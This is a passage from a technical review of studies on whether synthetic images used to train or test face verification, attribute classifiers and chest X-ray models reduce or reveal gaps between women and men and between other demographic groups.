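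The test set is also smaller than its number of pairs suggests. BFW has 25 photographs of each of 800 people, which allows up to 300 genuine pairs per person, but only 400 of the people are women and 400 are men. If the GAR varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumed figure), the 95% interval around any single gap in the table would be about ±2.8 points. The excess gap would be more certain, because both models were tested on the same people.

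Kotti and colleagues also counted faces generated by StyleGAN2-ADA and found that most were White and in their twenties, with no imbalance between women and men. But they fine-tuned on faces from DiscoFaceGAN, which they had not counted, so their results cannot show whether the count and the gender gap in verification performance agree for any one generator.

### Similar bias or higher bias?

A year later, Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* that a gender classifier labelled 50.2% of 500,000 DiscoFaceGAN images as women. These images were the training set of SynFace, one of three published models that they compared with a baseline trained on CASIA-WebFace. Another, USynthFace, was also trained on DiscoFaceGAN images, of which 51.4% showed women. The third, SFace, was trained on images from a GAN that had been trained on CASIA-WebFace.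 The share of men in those images was higher than the 55.2% in the original photographs, but the exact figure is uncertain because the printed percentages for men and women add up to 106%.

Huber and colleagues tested all four models on BFW. Accuracy here is the share of all genuine and impostor pairs that a model judges correctly, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Training faces | Accuracy, men (%) | Accuracy, women (%) | Gap | Skewed error ratio | Gender consistency |
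|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 93.45 | 91.52 | 1.93 | 1.29 | 0.95 |
| SFace | 92.38 | 89.67 | 2.71 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| SynFace | 80.52 | 77.96 | 2.56 | 1.13 | 0.71 |
| USynthFace | 81.27 | 78.27 | 3.00 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The paper's abstract calls the bias of the models trained on generated faces similar to that of the baseline, but its introduction calls it higher. All four models were more accurate for men, which supports the abstract, but the gap was 0.6 to 1.1 points larger after training on generated faces, which supports the introduction. The skewed error ratio fell for SynFace and USynthFace only because their error rates roughly tripled for men and rose by a slightly smaller factor for women. The lower ratio does not make SynFace fairer for women, whose error rate rose from 8.5% to 22.0%.

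Calling the gaps "similar" is still safer, because the excess gaps are small and the measurements are rough. Huber and colleagues state that most of their error rates are accurate to within 10% of their value, at 90% confidence. If the rates are no more precise than that and their errors are independent, the excess gap for SFace is 0.8 ± 1.7 points.

The models differed in their training methods as well as their training images, so an excess gap measured this way combines the effects of the generator and the training method. SFace's training pushed its embeddings towards those of a model trained on CASIA-WebFace, which may be why it came so close to the baseline. SynFace used a different loss function from the baseline. USynthFace was trained without identity labels on one image of each of 400,000 invented people, and learned by treating altered copies of an image as the same person.

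The last column of the table is a measure that Huber and colleagues introduced, the intra-identity attribute consistency ratio:

consistency = average over identities of (images with the identity's most common label ÷ all images of the identity)

If a classifier labels 40 of an identity's 50 images as women and 10 as men, the ratio for that identity is 0.8. The lowest possible ratio with two labels is 0.5. Real people have a ratio of 0.95 rather than 1, presumably because the classifier makes mistakes. SynFace's ratio is far lower, at 0.71, and Huber and colleagues suspect that SynFace blended men with women when it mixed identities.

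They suggest that low consistency may reduce bias. A model that must treat a male-looking and a female-looking face as the same person may learn to rely less on gender. Their evidence comes mainly from ethnicity, where the standard deviation across groups on BFW was 2.92 for the baseline, 2.41 for SynFace and 2.33 for USynthFace. But on a second test set, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), both models had a larger standard deviation than the baseline. The gender results don't support the idea either, since SynFace had by far the lowest consistency but a larger gap than the baseline.

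### Seven training sets and two test sets

Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, compared CASIA-WebFace with six artificial training sets. Five came from GANs, diffusion models or similar generators, and DigiFace came from computer graphics. The authors' own set, VFace10K, has 10,000 identities with 50 images each. They measured the GAR at an FAR of 10% on BFW and BA-test, with one threshold for everyone. BA-test has fewer images (3,600) but also balances head pose, brightness and image quality across groups.

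They report a gender gap for each of four ethnic groups. The table shows two averages of these gaps. The first ignores the direction of each gap, and the second includes it, so a negative value in the second means the gap favours women on average.

| Training faces | BA-test, average size | BA-test, with direction | BFW, average size | BFW, with direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
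| VFace10K | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| HSFace10K | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| IDiff-Face | 2.5 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| SFace | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| DCFace | 2.0 | −1.4 | 10.1 | −10.1 |
| DigiFace | 9.0 | −9.0 | 5.5 | −3.8 |

Wu, Singh and colleagues conclude that the model trained on real faces, from CASIA-WebFace, generally has less gender bias. They rely mainly on BA-test because it controls more of the differences between photographs. The real-face model had a smaller gender gap on BA-test than the models trained on any of the six artificial sets, but three of those six had slightly smaller gaps than it did on BFW. Where the artificial sets led to larger gaps, these often favoured women. On BFW, DCFace's model accepted 6.7 to 16.6 percentage points more of women's genuine pairs than of men's, depending on the ethnic group.

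The advantage of real faces on BA-test comes partly from the loose threshold. At an FAR of 10%, the CASIA-WebFace model accepted at least 98.8% of genuine pairs in every group, which leaves almost no room for a gap. If each group had 900 genuine pairs, which is consistent with the printed rates, the model wrongly rejected eight pairs of Indian men and two pairs of Indian women. Its error rate was therefore four times as high for men, although the gap was only 0.67 points. On the same assumption, the VFace10K model wrongly rejected 56 pairs of Indian men and 54 pairs of Indian women, so its error rates were much higher but nearly equal.

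Most of VFace10K's average gap on BA-test comes from Asian faces. Its model accepted 92.7% of genuine pairs of Asian men and 82.2% of genuine pairs of Asian women. With 900 independent pairs per group, the 95% interval for that 10.5-point gap is about ±3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gaps in the other three groups were below two points and could be due to chance.

### Why do the studies disagree?

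**The baselines differ even when the data are the same.** Huber and colleagues and Wu, Singh and colleagues both trained on CASIA-WebFace and tested on BFW. The gap was 1.93 points in men's favour in one study and about 0.5 in women's favour in the other. This difference of 2.4 points is larger than any excess gap that Huber and colleagues found. It may arise because one study measured accuracy, which counts false accepts as errors, and the other measured the GAR, which ignores them. If both models gave pairs of women higher similarities, women would have a higher GAR but also more false accepts. Neither paper reports the FAR by gender, which would show whether this happened. The two models also used different loss functions, which could contribute to the difference.

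The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. In Kotti and colleagues' results, the baseline's gap was 5.68 points at an FAR of 1% and 1.31 points at 10%. Wu, Singh and colleagues tested only at 10%, so the small gaps they found for CASIA-WebFace may be larger at thresholds strict enough for security.

The gender gap differs more between generators than between generated faces as a whole and real ones. On BFW, SFace's average gap favoured men by 2.4 points, while DCFace's favoured women by 10.1. All three generated sets that Huber and colleagues studied are also early ones. In the review by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, models trained on these sets averaged between 67.9% and 78.3% accuracy on five standard tests, compared with 94.7% for CASIA-WebFace and 94.1% for VariFace, the best generated set of similar size. Wu, Singh and colleagues achieved higher accuracy with larger versions of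 VFace (4 and 12 million images) than with CASIA-WebFace, but they left those versions out of their bias tests.

Wu, Singh and colleagues found that low identity consistency goes with low accuracy, but has no such clear link with the gender gap. They measured consistency by using a face recognition model to compare the images of each identity, so the measure also reflects cases where two different women appear under one identity, which gender labels would not reveal. DigiFace was about as consistent as CASIA-WebFace but had the largest gaps on BA-test, whereas VFace10K, more consistent than most generated sets, had the smallest on BFW. A set can also be consistent and varied and still differ from real faces. *SteerFace* (2026) found that the average face in several generated sets leaned towards a particular look, which weakened recognition.

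In *Fairer Analysis and Demographically Balanced Face Generation for Fairer Face Verification*, Fournier-Montgieux, Soumm and colleagues (2024) removed some of these differences by training the same network with the same loss on sets of 10,000 identities with about 50 images each. They divided people into eight groups by gender and ethnicity and reported the largest difference in either GAR or FAR between any two groups.

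| Training faces | RFW | BFW | FAVCI2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 22.0 | 14.9 | 28.5 |
| SynFace | 24.9 | 23.2 | 26.4 |
| DigiFace | 25.6 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
| DCFace | 32.7 | 21.5 | 18.9 |

Even with matched training, the result depended on the test set. Training on each of the three artificial sets produced larger differences than training on real faces when the models were tested on RFW and BFW, but smaller ones on FAVCI2D, a third collection of real faces. These differences combine gender with ethnicity, and ethnicity probably accounts for much of them. When Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues used a regression to hold age, pose and gender constant, the model trained on DCFace had an FAR 35 points higher for African than for White faces on RFW. After they balanced DCFace's faces by ethnicity and gender, the difference between women and men in the same regression was not statistically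 significant.

Newer work has measured gaps between races rather than genders. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) found that synthetic low-resolution training images raised accuracy but did not consistently reduce differences in FAR between four ethnic groups. *SynthFaces* (2026) uses the skewed error ratio to compare models across races, but its own model averages only 76.4% accuracy on standard tests, and the ratio can look good simply because errors are common in every group. The most recent direct comparison for gender appears to be the 2025 work by Wu, Singh and colleagues.

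## Does balancing women and men in the generated images close the gap?

If a classifier works less well for women because the generator produced too few images of them, producing more should shrink the gap. Researchers can test this by changing the proportions of women and men in the generated images, keeping the generator and training method the same, and training the classifier again. Any gap that remains needs another explanation, such as images of women being less varied or less like real photographs than images of men.

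### Balanced overall or within each label?

Equal numbers of women and men overall are not enough to close the gap. Suppose a researcher trains a smile classifier on 2,000 generated faces, half of them smiling. The table shows three possible training sets.

| Training set | Smiling women | Smiling men | Unsmiling women | Unsmiling men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal overall | 100 | 900 | 900 | 100 |
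| Same share of women in each label | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| Equal within each label | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The set that is equal overall has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, so counting them would reveal no imbalance. A classifier trained on it could still ignore mouths, label every man as smiling and every woman as unsmiling, and correctly label 90% of the training faces. On test photographs with equal numbers in all four groups, it would correctly label every smiling man and unsmiling woman and mislabel everyone else. Its accuracy would be 50% for each gender, so the accuracy gap would be zero, while the true-positive-rate gap for smiling would be 100 points.

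When women make up the same share of each label, gender doesn't predict smiling, but the classifier has only 400 women to learn from. Putting equal numbers of women and men in each label also keeps gender from predicting smiling, and gives the classifier as many women as men to learn from.

Because the accuracy gap can miss a shortcut like this, studies of balancing usually report worst-group accuracy. They divide the test set into groups by label and gender, such as smiling women, and report the lowest accuracy among them. This number alone doesn't show which group scored lowest, so it can't be converted into a downstream gap. It is also slightly too low on average, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores.

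### Pretraining on balanced images

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, tested balancing on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces, with smiling as the label. They removed photographs until one gender made up 90% of each label, and repeated this at 95%, 97%, 99% and 99.9%. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate equal numbers of faces for each combination of gender and expression, trained a classifier on these faces, and finished training it on the skewed photographs.

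The table averages the results over the five levels of skew. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how far the worst group fell below the average of the other three.

| Generated images used first | Worst group (%) | Average of four groups (%) | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 81.2 | 29.7 |
| Same skew as the photographs | 69.6 | 84.4 | 19.7 |
| Gender left out of the prompts | 77.6 | 86.4 | 11.7 |
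| Equal within each label | 82.3 | 88.6 | 8.4 |

The comparison between skewed and balanced generated images comes closest to isolating the effect of the proportions of women and men. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 12.7 points and cut the shortfall by more than half. But skewed generated images had already added 10.7 points, so nearly half of the total improvement came without balancing.

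Results were 4.7 points worse when the prompts left out gender. Qraitem and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion generated unequal numbers of women and men from these prompts, which is plausible, but they don't report the counts.

Balancing women and men in the generated images still left the lowest-scoring group 8.4 points behind. Some of this gap is bias from picking the lowest of four scores, and some may come from the second stage of training, which uses skewed photographs again.

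### Why not mix the real and generated images?

The obvious way to balance a skewed dataset is to generate only the missing images. For example, a set of real photographs might have the same counts as the set that was equal overall: 100 smiling women, 900 smiling men, 900 unsmiling women and 100 unsmiling men. Adding 800 generated images each of smiling women and unsmiling men would bring every group to 900.

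Every generated woman now smiles, while 90% of the real women don't. A classifier that detects traces of the generation process, as the models in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* did, can learn that generated women smile and real women do not. The test photographs are all real, so it would still misclassify smiling women.

Adding the same number of generated images to every group doesn't help either, because the real women in the training set are still mostly unsmiling. Qraitem and colleagues prove that if the researcher keeps every real photograph, no set of added images can make the label independent of gender and image source together. Discarding photographs until the real groups are equal would avoid the problem, but in this example it would leave only 100 per group.

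The proposed solution is to train the classifier in two stages, first on generated images and then on real ones, so that it never sees both in the same stage. With a vision transformer, worst-group accuracy on CelebA-HQ was 54.2% without generated images. Using generated images to fill the gaps in the real set raised it to 64.9%, and adding a balanced generated set raised it to 60.1%. The two-stage method reached 82.8% with the same number of generated images.

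A later experiment on hair colour found an even larger difference. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. Ordinary training on the real photographs gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%. Adding generated images until all groups were the same size gave 46.7%. Training on generated images first and real ones second gave 84.1%.

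That comparison overstates the effect of separating the images, because Basu and colleagues also froze the network after the first stage and retrained only its last layer. That layer turns the network's features into a label, so the skewed photographs could change how the classifier used its features but not the features themselves.

### Generating images or reweighting real ones

Researchers can also counter an imbalance without generating images. GroupDRO, a standard method, gives more weight during training to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. If GroupDRO works as well as training on balanced generated images, those images add little.

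Basu and colleagues compared GroupDRO with several ways of generating the images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 both as released and fine-tuned separately on real photographs from each group. For the fine-tuning they used either LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or DreamBooth, which ties a new token in the prompt to a few example images. In a variant called Clustered DreamBooth, they divided each group into up to 20 clusters of similar photographs and fine-tuned a model on each. They generated 5,000 images per group with each method and kept the 75% with the highest CLIP scores. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for blond hair, on the original CelebA and on a version in which 99.9% of the training photographs match the stereotype.

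| Method | Original CelebA | 99.9% skew |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on real photographs | 47.8 | 31.7 |
| GroupDRO on real photographs | 88.9 | 27.2 |
| Two-stage method of Qraitem and colleagues | 68.9 | 22.8 |
| Stable Diffusion as released | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | 73.5 |
| DreamBooth | 82.1 | 78.8 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.1 | 81.8 |

On the original dataset, reweighting beat every method that used generated images. GroupDRO adds no photographs, so the rise from 47.8% to 88.9% must come from changing how much each group counts. This is strong evidence that proportions caused most of the problem in this dataset. The smallest group still had 1,387 photographs, apparently enough for the model to learn from once they had more weight.

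At 99.9% skew, there are hardly any blond men for GroupDRO to reweight, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training. There were also too few blond men to fine-tune on, so Basu and colleagues generated images of them with models fine-tuned on blond women. In this pipeline, the generated images kept worst-group accuracy above 73%.

The poor results for Qraitem and colleagues' two-stage method should be treated with caution because a rival team, Basu and colleagues, produced them. In the original paper, performance stayed stable as the skew increased. Basu and colleagues say that the method needs extensive tuning because its second stage retrains the whole network on skewed data. But after the first stage, their version of the method already had a worst-group accuracy of only 48.9% on real photographs, compared with 78.3% for their own pipeline with Stable Diffusion as released. Both had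 been trained only on balanced images from Stable Diffusion, so the 29-point difference must come from the prompts, the selection of images or the training method. This difference is larger than most of the effects that balancing studies try to measure.

The original paper also found reweighting less effective than the table suggests. On average across CelebA-HQ and two other datasets, mostly with severe skew, the two-stage method alone had a worst-group accuracy of 70.3%. Pretraining on generated images raised GroupDRO's accuracy by about 13 points, to about 73%, so GroupDRO alone must have scored about 60%. Generated images seem worth using mainly when a group is almost absent from the real data.

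### Balanced faces

The evidence from face verification is less encouraging. In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024) balanced four ethnic groups but not gender, so their study tests balancing as a method but not its effect on the gender gap. They combined 5,000 real people from BUPT-Balancedface with 5,000 generated ones, with 1,250 people from each ethnic group in each set.

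The generators did not produce balanced sets of faces by themselves. A classifier labelled only 141 of about 10,000 identities from the GAN-based ExFaceGAN as African. The researchers therefore generated new identities, guided by the same classifier, until each group had 1,250.

The table shows accuracy on RFW, without extra alterations to the training images. The skewed error ratios printed in the paper match ratios of accuracy rather than error, so the last column gives ratios recalculated from the accuracies for all four groups.

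| Training faces | African (%) | White (%) | Standard deviation, four groups | Highest ÷ lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real, unbalanced) | 87.5 | 94.0 | 2.91 | 2.26 |
| BUPT (real, balanced) | 72.7 | 79.4 | 2.72 | 1.32 |
| BUPT + ExFaceGAN | 73.1 | 79.7 | 2.41 | 1.33 |
| BUPT + DCFace | 78.6 | 86.4 | 3.06 | 1.57 |
| BUPT + IDiff-Face | 79.5 | 85.8 | 2.33 | 1.45 |

Every model was most accurate on White faces, although four of the five training sets had equal numbers from each group. Replacing half of the people in the balanced real set with generated ones reduced the standard deviation for two generators and increased it for the third, and the error ratio did not fall for any of them. With random alterations to the training images, the standard deviations for the combined sets ranged from 3.04 to 3.34, compared with 3.21 for balanced real faces and 3.00 for the unbalanced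 CASIA-WebFace.

Atzori and colleagues conclude that balanced generated faces had minimal impact on fairness. But they didn't train on the same generator's unbalanced output, so they tested only the effect of replacing balanced real faces with balanced generated ones. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues balanced one generator's faces by gender and ethnicity, after which the difference between women and men was not statistically significant.

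*SynthFaces* reports clearer gains from balance. Its images come from a generator that takes age, race and gender as separate inputs, and its authors used them to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The questions asked for the gender, race or age of the person shown. For a trait T that the model must name and a trait S that divides people into groups, the disparity is:

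Δ(T, S) = highest accuracy on T in any group of S − lowest accuracy on T in any group of S

If the model identifies age correctly for 80% of men and 74% of women, Δ(age, gender) is 6 points. The paper averages Δ over all six ordered pairs of the three traits.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average disparity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA before fine-tuning | 0.645 | 0.176 |
| Fine-tuned on Vec2Face images | 0.559 | 0.263 |
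| Fine-tuned on SynthFaces images | 0.797 | 0.138 |

The disparity was 12.5 points lower with SynthFaces than with Vec2Face. But each fine-tuned model was tested on images from its own training source, so the test images differed, and none were real photographs. The SynthFaces pipeline had also discarded images that did not match their labels, which may have made its test easier. The disparity is an average over six pairs, only two of which compare women with men, so it doesn't show whether the disparity fell for those two.

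The evidence from real photographs in *SynthFaces* comes from face verification. On BFW, the disparity in accuracy was 0.043 for its model and 0.087 for Vec2Face's. As with the results by race, the smaller disparity is hard to count as a success, because the *SynthFaces* model's accuracy on the standard tests averaged 17 points lower than Vec2Face's.

### Chest X-rays by sex

Ibrahim and colleagues kept the mix of patients the same and varied the generator instead. They trained classifiers only on generated chest X-rays and tested them on real ones. They compared three generators: CompDiff, which receives age, sex and race separately from the clinical description; RoentGen-v2, which receives all of this information in the prompt; and FairDiffusion, which adjusts the weight of each demographic group during training.

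| Generator | AUC | Underdiagnosis rate |
|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of X-rays with a disease that the classifier labels as having no finding. Even the best classifier had a rate of 40%. CompDiff also led in the evaluation by sex, but that result is a summary score, not separate scores for women and men.

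In a second experiment, CompDiff and RoentGen-v2 each generated four training sets, matched in size and requested patient mix. Three sets followed the demographics of the real data, with 62,094, 124,188 and 186,282 images, and the fourth had roughly equal numbers for each combination of age, sex and race. Averaged over the four sets, training on CompDiff's images gave an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.785 for RoentGen-v2's (95% interval for the difference, 0.007 to 0.016). Because the requested patients were the same, this advantage must come from the images rather than the demographic proportions.

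The same experiment provides much less evidence about the effect of balancing. The balanced set had about 415,000 images, more than twice as many as the largest natural one, so size and balance changed together. Ibrahim and colleagues also don't break these results down by sex. A large effect would be surprising anyway, because women already make up 48% of the real test images and the balancing mostly changed the mix of ages and races.

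Ibrahim and colleagues do report results by sex for classifiers trained on generated X-rays and then on real ones. Across 48 training configurations, using CompDiff instead of RoentGen-v2 raised AUC by a median of 0.0052 for women and 0.0033 for men. On CheXpert, an external dataset, the gains were 0.0063 and 0.0060. Both sexes benefited, and the difference between their gains is tiny. Ibrahim and colleagues say that these results do not establish that disparities narrowed.

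Here too, classifiers did worse when they trained on real and generated X-rays mixed together than in separate stages, although these scores cover all patients together. On CheXpert, mixing gave an AUC of 0.753 with CompDiff and 0.759 with RoentGen-v2, compared with 0.784 and 0.781 for separate stages.

FairGen, a 2026 method that Ibrahim and colleagues describe but did not retrain for comparison, changes both the proportions and the images themselves. It resamples the training data, encourages variety, and adjusts the generator to physicians' preferences. Combining these changes may be sensible for producing better X-rays, but if the gap shrank, it would be unclear which change had helped.

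### Equal numbers, unequal images

Balancing gives each group the same number of images but does not make them equally useful. Basu and colleagues measured FID (lower is better) separately for each group in CelebA. Every method in the table supplied the same number of images per group. The last column shows worst-group accuracy on real photographs for models trained only on the generated images.

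| Generator | FID, blond women | FID, blond men | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion as released | 78.1 | 92.5 | 78.3 |
| DreamBooth | 47.0 | 58.5 | 81.7 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 38.5 | 46.9 | 83.9 |

Generated images of blond men always resembled real photographs less closely than generated images of blond women did. Part of the difference may come from the smaller number of real photographs of blond men, because FID is higher for small samples. As the generated images of both groups became more like real photographs, worst-group accuracy rose by 5.6 points, while the number of images of each group stayed the same.

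Variety had a larger effect on UTKFace, a collection of faces of all ages. The classifier had to tell women and girls from men and boys, and the training photographs included few girls and very few men. With equal numbers of generated images from each group, worst-group accuracy after both stages was 57.9% with DreamBooth and 76.0% with Clustered DreamBooth. Ordinary training on real photographs gave 74.3%, so adding balanced images from plain DreamBooth lowered worst-group accuracy. Basu and colleagues found that DreamBooth's pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and ethnicities, while those from Clustered DreamBooth were more varied.

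Balanced prompts don't ensure variety either. *SynthFaces* generated 1,000 faces with Flux.2, a recent text-to-image model, from a generic prompt and another 1,000 from prompts that cycled through demographic descriptions. The second set was much closer to an equal mix of ages, races and genders, but its faces were more alike. The average distance from each face to its nearest neighbour fell from 0.257 to 0.201.

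Deliberately lowering image quality had a smaller effect. Qraitem and colleagues pixelated and blurred their generated UTKFace images and added noise, while keeping the groups equal. Worst-group accuracy fell from 56.2% to 50.6%, each with a margin of about 4 points. They degraded the images of every group in the same way, so this doesn't show what happens when only the images of women are poor.

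The experiments indicate that the proportions of women and men are a major cause of low worst-group accuracy when gender and label are strongly linked, as with smiling and blond hair. The fidelity and variety of the images account for some of the shortfall that remains after balancing. How much of a gap between women and men they explain is unknown, because the studies that balanced gender within labels report only worst-group accuracy, and the X-ray study, which reports gains by sex, did not isolate the effect of balancing.

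Image generators can also fail to produce the balance requested. In the version of UTKFace with 99.9% skew, Basu and colleagues had to generate images of girls with models fine-tuned on boys. Some of the resulting images showed boys, and many were greyscale or unlike the rest of the dataset. The groups were equal in size according to their labels, but accuracy for real girls was 60.5%, compared with 76.0% when the generator could learn from real photographs of girls.

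## What does a gap mean when a finished model is tested on generated images?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a model on generated images and tested it on real ones. They can also take a finished model trained on real images, run it on generated images of women and men, and compare the results. This is attractive because real test images of some groups are scarce. White men dominate the standard sets of real test faces, as *SynthFaces* points out, but a generator can produce as many images of older Black women as a researcher asks for.

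*How good is my GAN?* calls this design the GAN-test. The score is the share of a classifier's answers that match the requested categories, and it should be close to the classifier's accuracy on new real images. A much lower score means the generated images are poor or don't show the requested categories. A much higher score suggests that the generator memorised its training images, which were also used to train the classifier.

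GAN-test is sensitive to image quality but not to variety. Corrupting up to 20% of the pixels in real CIFAR-10 pictures lowered GAN-test from 82% to 15% but hardly changed GAN-train. A generator that had memorised a single training image would score very well on GAN-test. A generator could therefore draw nearly the same woman every time without widening the gender gap on this test.

### Wrong labels can create a gap or hide one

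A gap on generated images may come from the tested model, from images that fit their labels less well for one gender, or from both. Suppose a researcher asks a generator for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, half of them smiling, and tests a smile classifier on the results, using the prompts as labels. The labels are right for all the men but wrong for 100 of the women, because the generator added a smile the prompt didn't ask for or left out one it did. A classifier that judged every face correctly would score 100% for men and 90% for women.

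If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, then for a yes-or-no task:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Here a is the classifier's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. The second term is there because a mistaken classifier sometimes agrees with a mistaken label. The same 10% of wrong labels has different effects on different classifiers:

| True accuracy, men | True accuracy, women | Measured, men | Measured, women | Measured gap |
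|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

In the last row, the wrong labels hide a real gap in women's favour.

Images that show the wrong gender also shrink the measured gap, because they partly mix the two groups. If they make up a share m of each group, the measured gap is (1 − 2m) times the true one. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, generated chest CT images for patients of a requested age and sex. A separate classifier recognised the requested sex in only about 85% of them. If every mismatch came from the generator and both sexes were equally affected, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7. Some of the mismatches are probably the sex classifier's mistakes, so the real effect should be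 smaller.

### Is it the same person?

In face verification, the label records whether two images show the same person, but text-to-image generators are bad at drawing the same person twice. Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues tried to get around this in *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023) by putting a name in the prompt and generating five images for each. The names covered women and men from four ethnic groups, both celebrities and unknown people. The generators were Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. They also edited the faces to add a smile, sunglasses or facial hair, or to change the person's age. The researchers then measured how accurately FaceNet, an established face recognition model, verified these faces and real ones.

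FaceNet was less accurate on generated faces than on real ones in every demographic group, except that it was more accurate on Realistic Vision's White celebrities than on real White faces. It was also often notably less accurate when both images came from the same demographic group than when the second could come from any group. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that face recognition models respond to demographics in generated faces much as they do in real ones. This is a reasonable conclusion about the verifier, because the pattern appears on real faces too. They don't draw a conclusion about whether FaceNet verified women or men more accurately.

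The researchers attribute the lower accuracy on generated faces to the generators, which learned from a limited and unrepresentative sample of internet images. The verification scores alone can't establish this, because many of the identity labels were doubtful. When given the names of unknown people, the generators drew different people for the same name so often that the researchers discarded Stable Diffusion's images and filtered Realistic Vision's by hand. Some of the faces had the wrong sex. After filtering, 450 of 800 faces remained. Most of the Asian and Indian women had four or five of their five images left, while most of the White and Black men had one or two. The researchers did not filter the celebrity images, which had the same problem to a lesser extent. When FaceNet judged that two of these images showed different people, it may have been right.

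Human ratings give more direct evidence about the images. Online participants rated quality on a five-point scale:

| Generated faces | Women | Men | Loss after editing, women | Loss after editing, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision, unknown people | 4.43 | 4.46 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Realistic Vision, celebrities | 4.17 | 4.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, celebrities | 4.11 | 4.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

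Women's and men's faces were almost equal before editing, but editing damaged the women's more. The averages combine all five edits, including adding facial hair, which may account for part of the difference. A researcher who edits generated faces to make a test set more varied could therefore make the set worse, especially for women.

The paper's introduction says that faces from majority groups received higher ratings, but its results only partly support this. White faces had the highest average rating for Realistic Vision's unknown people (4.52) but the lowest for Stable Diffusion's celebrities (4.04), where the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

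### One classifier, three generated test sets

In the CompDiff study, Ibrahim and colleagues measured how far a generated test set would mislead someone who used it to assess a model, which quality ratings don't show. They trained one classifier on real chest X-rays, then tested it on 7,039 real images and on three generated sets of the same size and patient mix. The table shows how far the classifier's result on each generated set was from its result on the real images.

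| Generator | Underdiagnosis rate | AUC, all patients | AUC, average over sex, race and age groups | AUC, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 0.097 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.075 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.284 | 0.066 | 0.083 | 0.135 |

The classifier was the same each time, so the differences between the rows must come from the images. Even on CompDiff's images, the measured underdiagnosis rate was off by 9.7 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gender gaps researchers look for. This error would cancel out in a comparison between women and men only if it were equal for both.

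AUC was much closer to the real value, probably because it depends only on how the classifier ranks images. Underdiagnosis depends on a fixed threshold, so it changes if the classifier generally scores generated X-rays higher or lower than real ones.

In a second experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues examined whether generated images could replace real ones for testing the classifier on rare combinations of age, sex and race. They first estimated the classifier's AUC in 27 groups using 28,174 real X-rays that neither the generators nor the classifier had seen. They then compared these reference values with estimates from a much smaller real test set and from generated images. In the nine rarest groups, the average error was 0.074 with the small real set and 0.023 with CompDiff's images. In the nine most common groups, the small real set was more accurate, with an average error of 0.010 against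 0.038 for CompDiff's images.

This reversal makes sense because errors due to chance shrink as the number of images grows, while a generator's systematic mistakes remain however many images it produces. The small real set had only 6 to 47 images for each of the rarest groups, so chance had a large influence. For Asian women aged 60 to 80, the reference AUC was 0.783. CompDiff's images gave 0.777, while 51 real images gave 0.878.

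The reference is uncertain in the rarest groups, where its 95% intervals were 0.095 wide on average. That is too wide to rank the generators there with any confidence, since FairDiffusion's error was 0.030 and RoentGen-v2's was 0.037. The experiment also used only one classifier.

CompDiff's images gave narrower intervals than the small real set in these groups, 0.110 wide compared with 0.167. But Ibrahim and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling images, so the intervals don't account for the generator's errors. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cites work in which treating synthetic data as real produced biased estimates and badly miscalibrated intervals.

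The chest CT study by Ibrahim and colleagues used five classifiers and five generated test sets. Groups of patients ranked in the same order on the generated images as on a large real test set by two measures, one of which was the share of COVID-19 cases that the classifiers detected. The researchers recommend generated images for ranking groups but not for estimating how well a classifier performs in each. The agreement in ranking may be overstated, because the generator was trained on 62,829 of the 87,798 real images from which the researchers drew the real test set. The CompDiff study avoided this overlap.

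### False accepts among women

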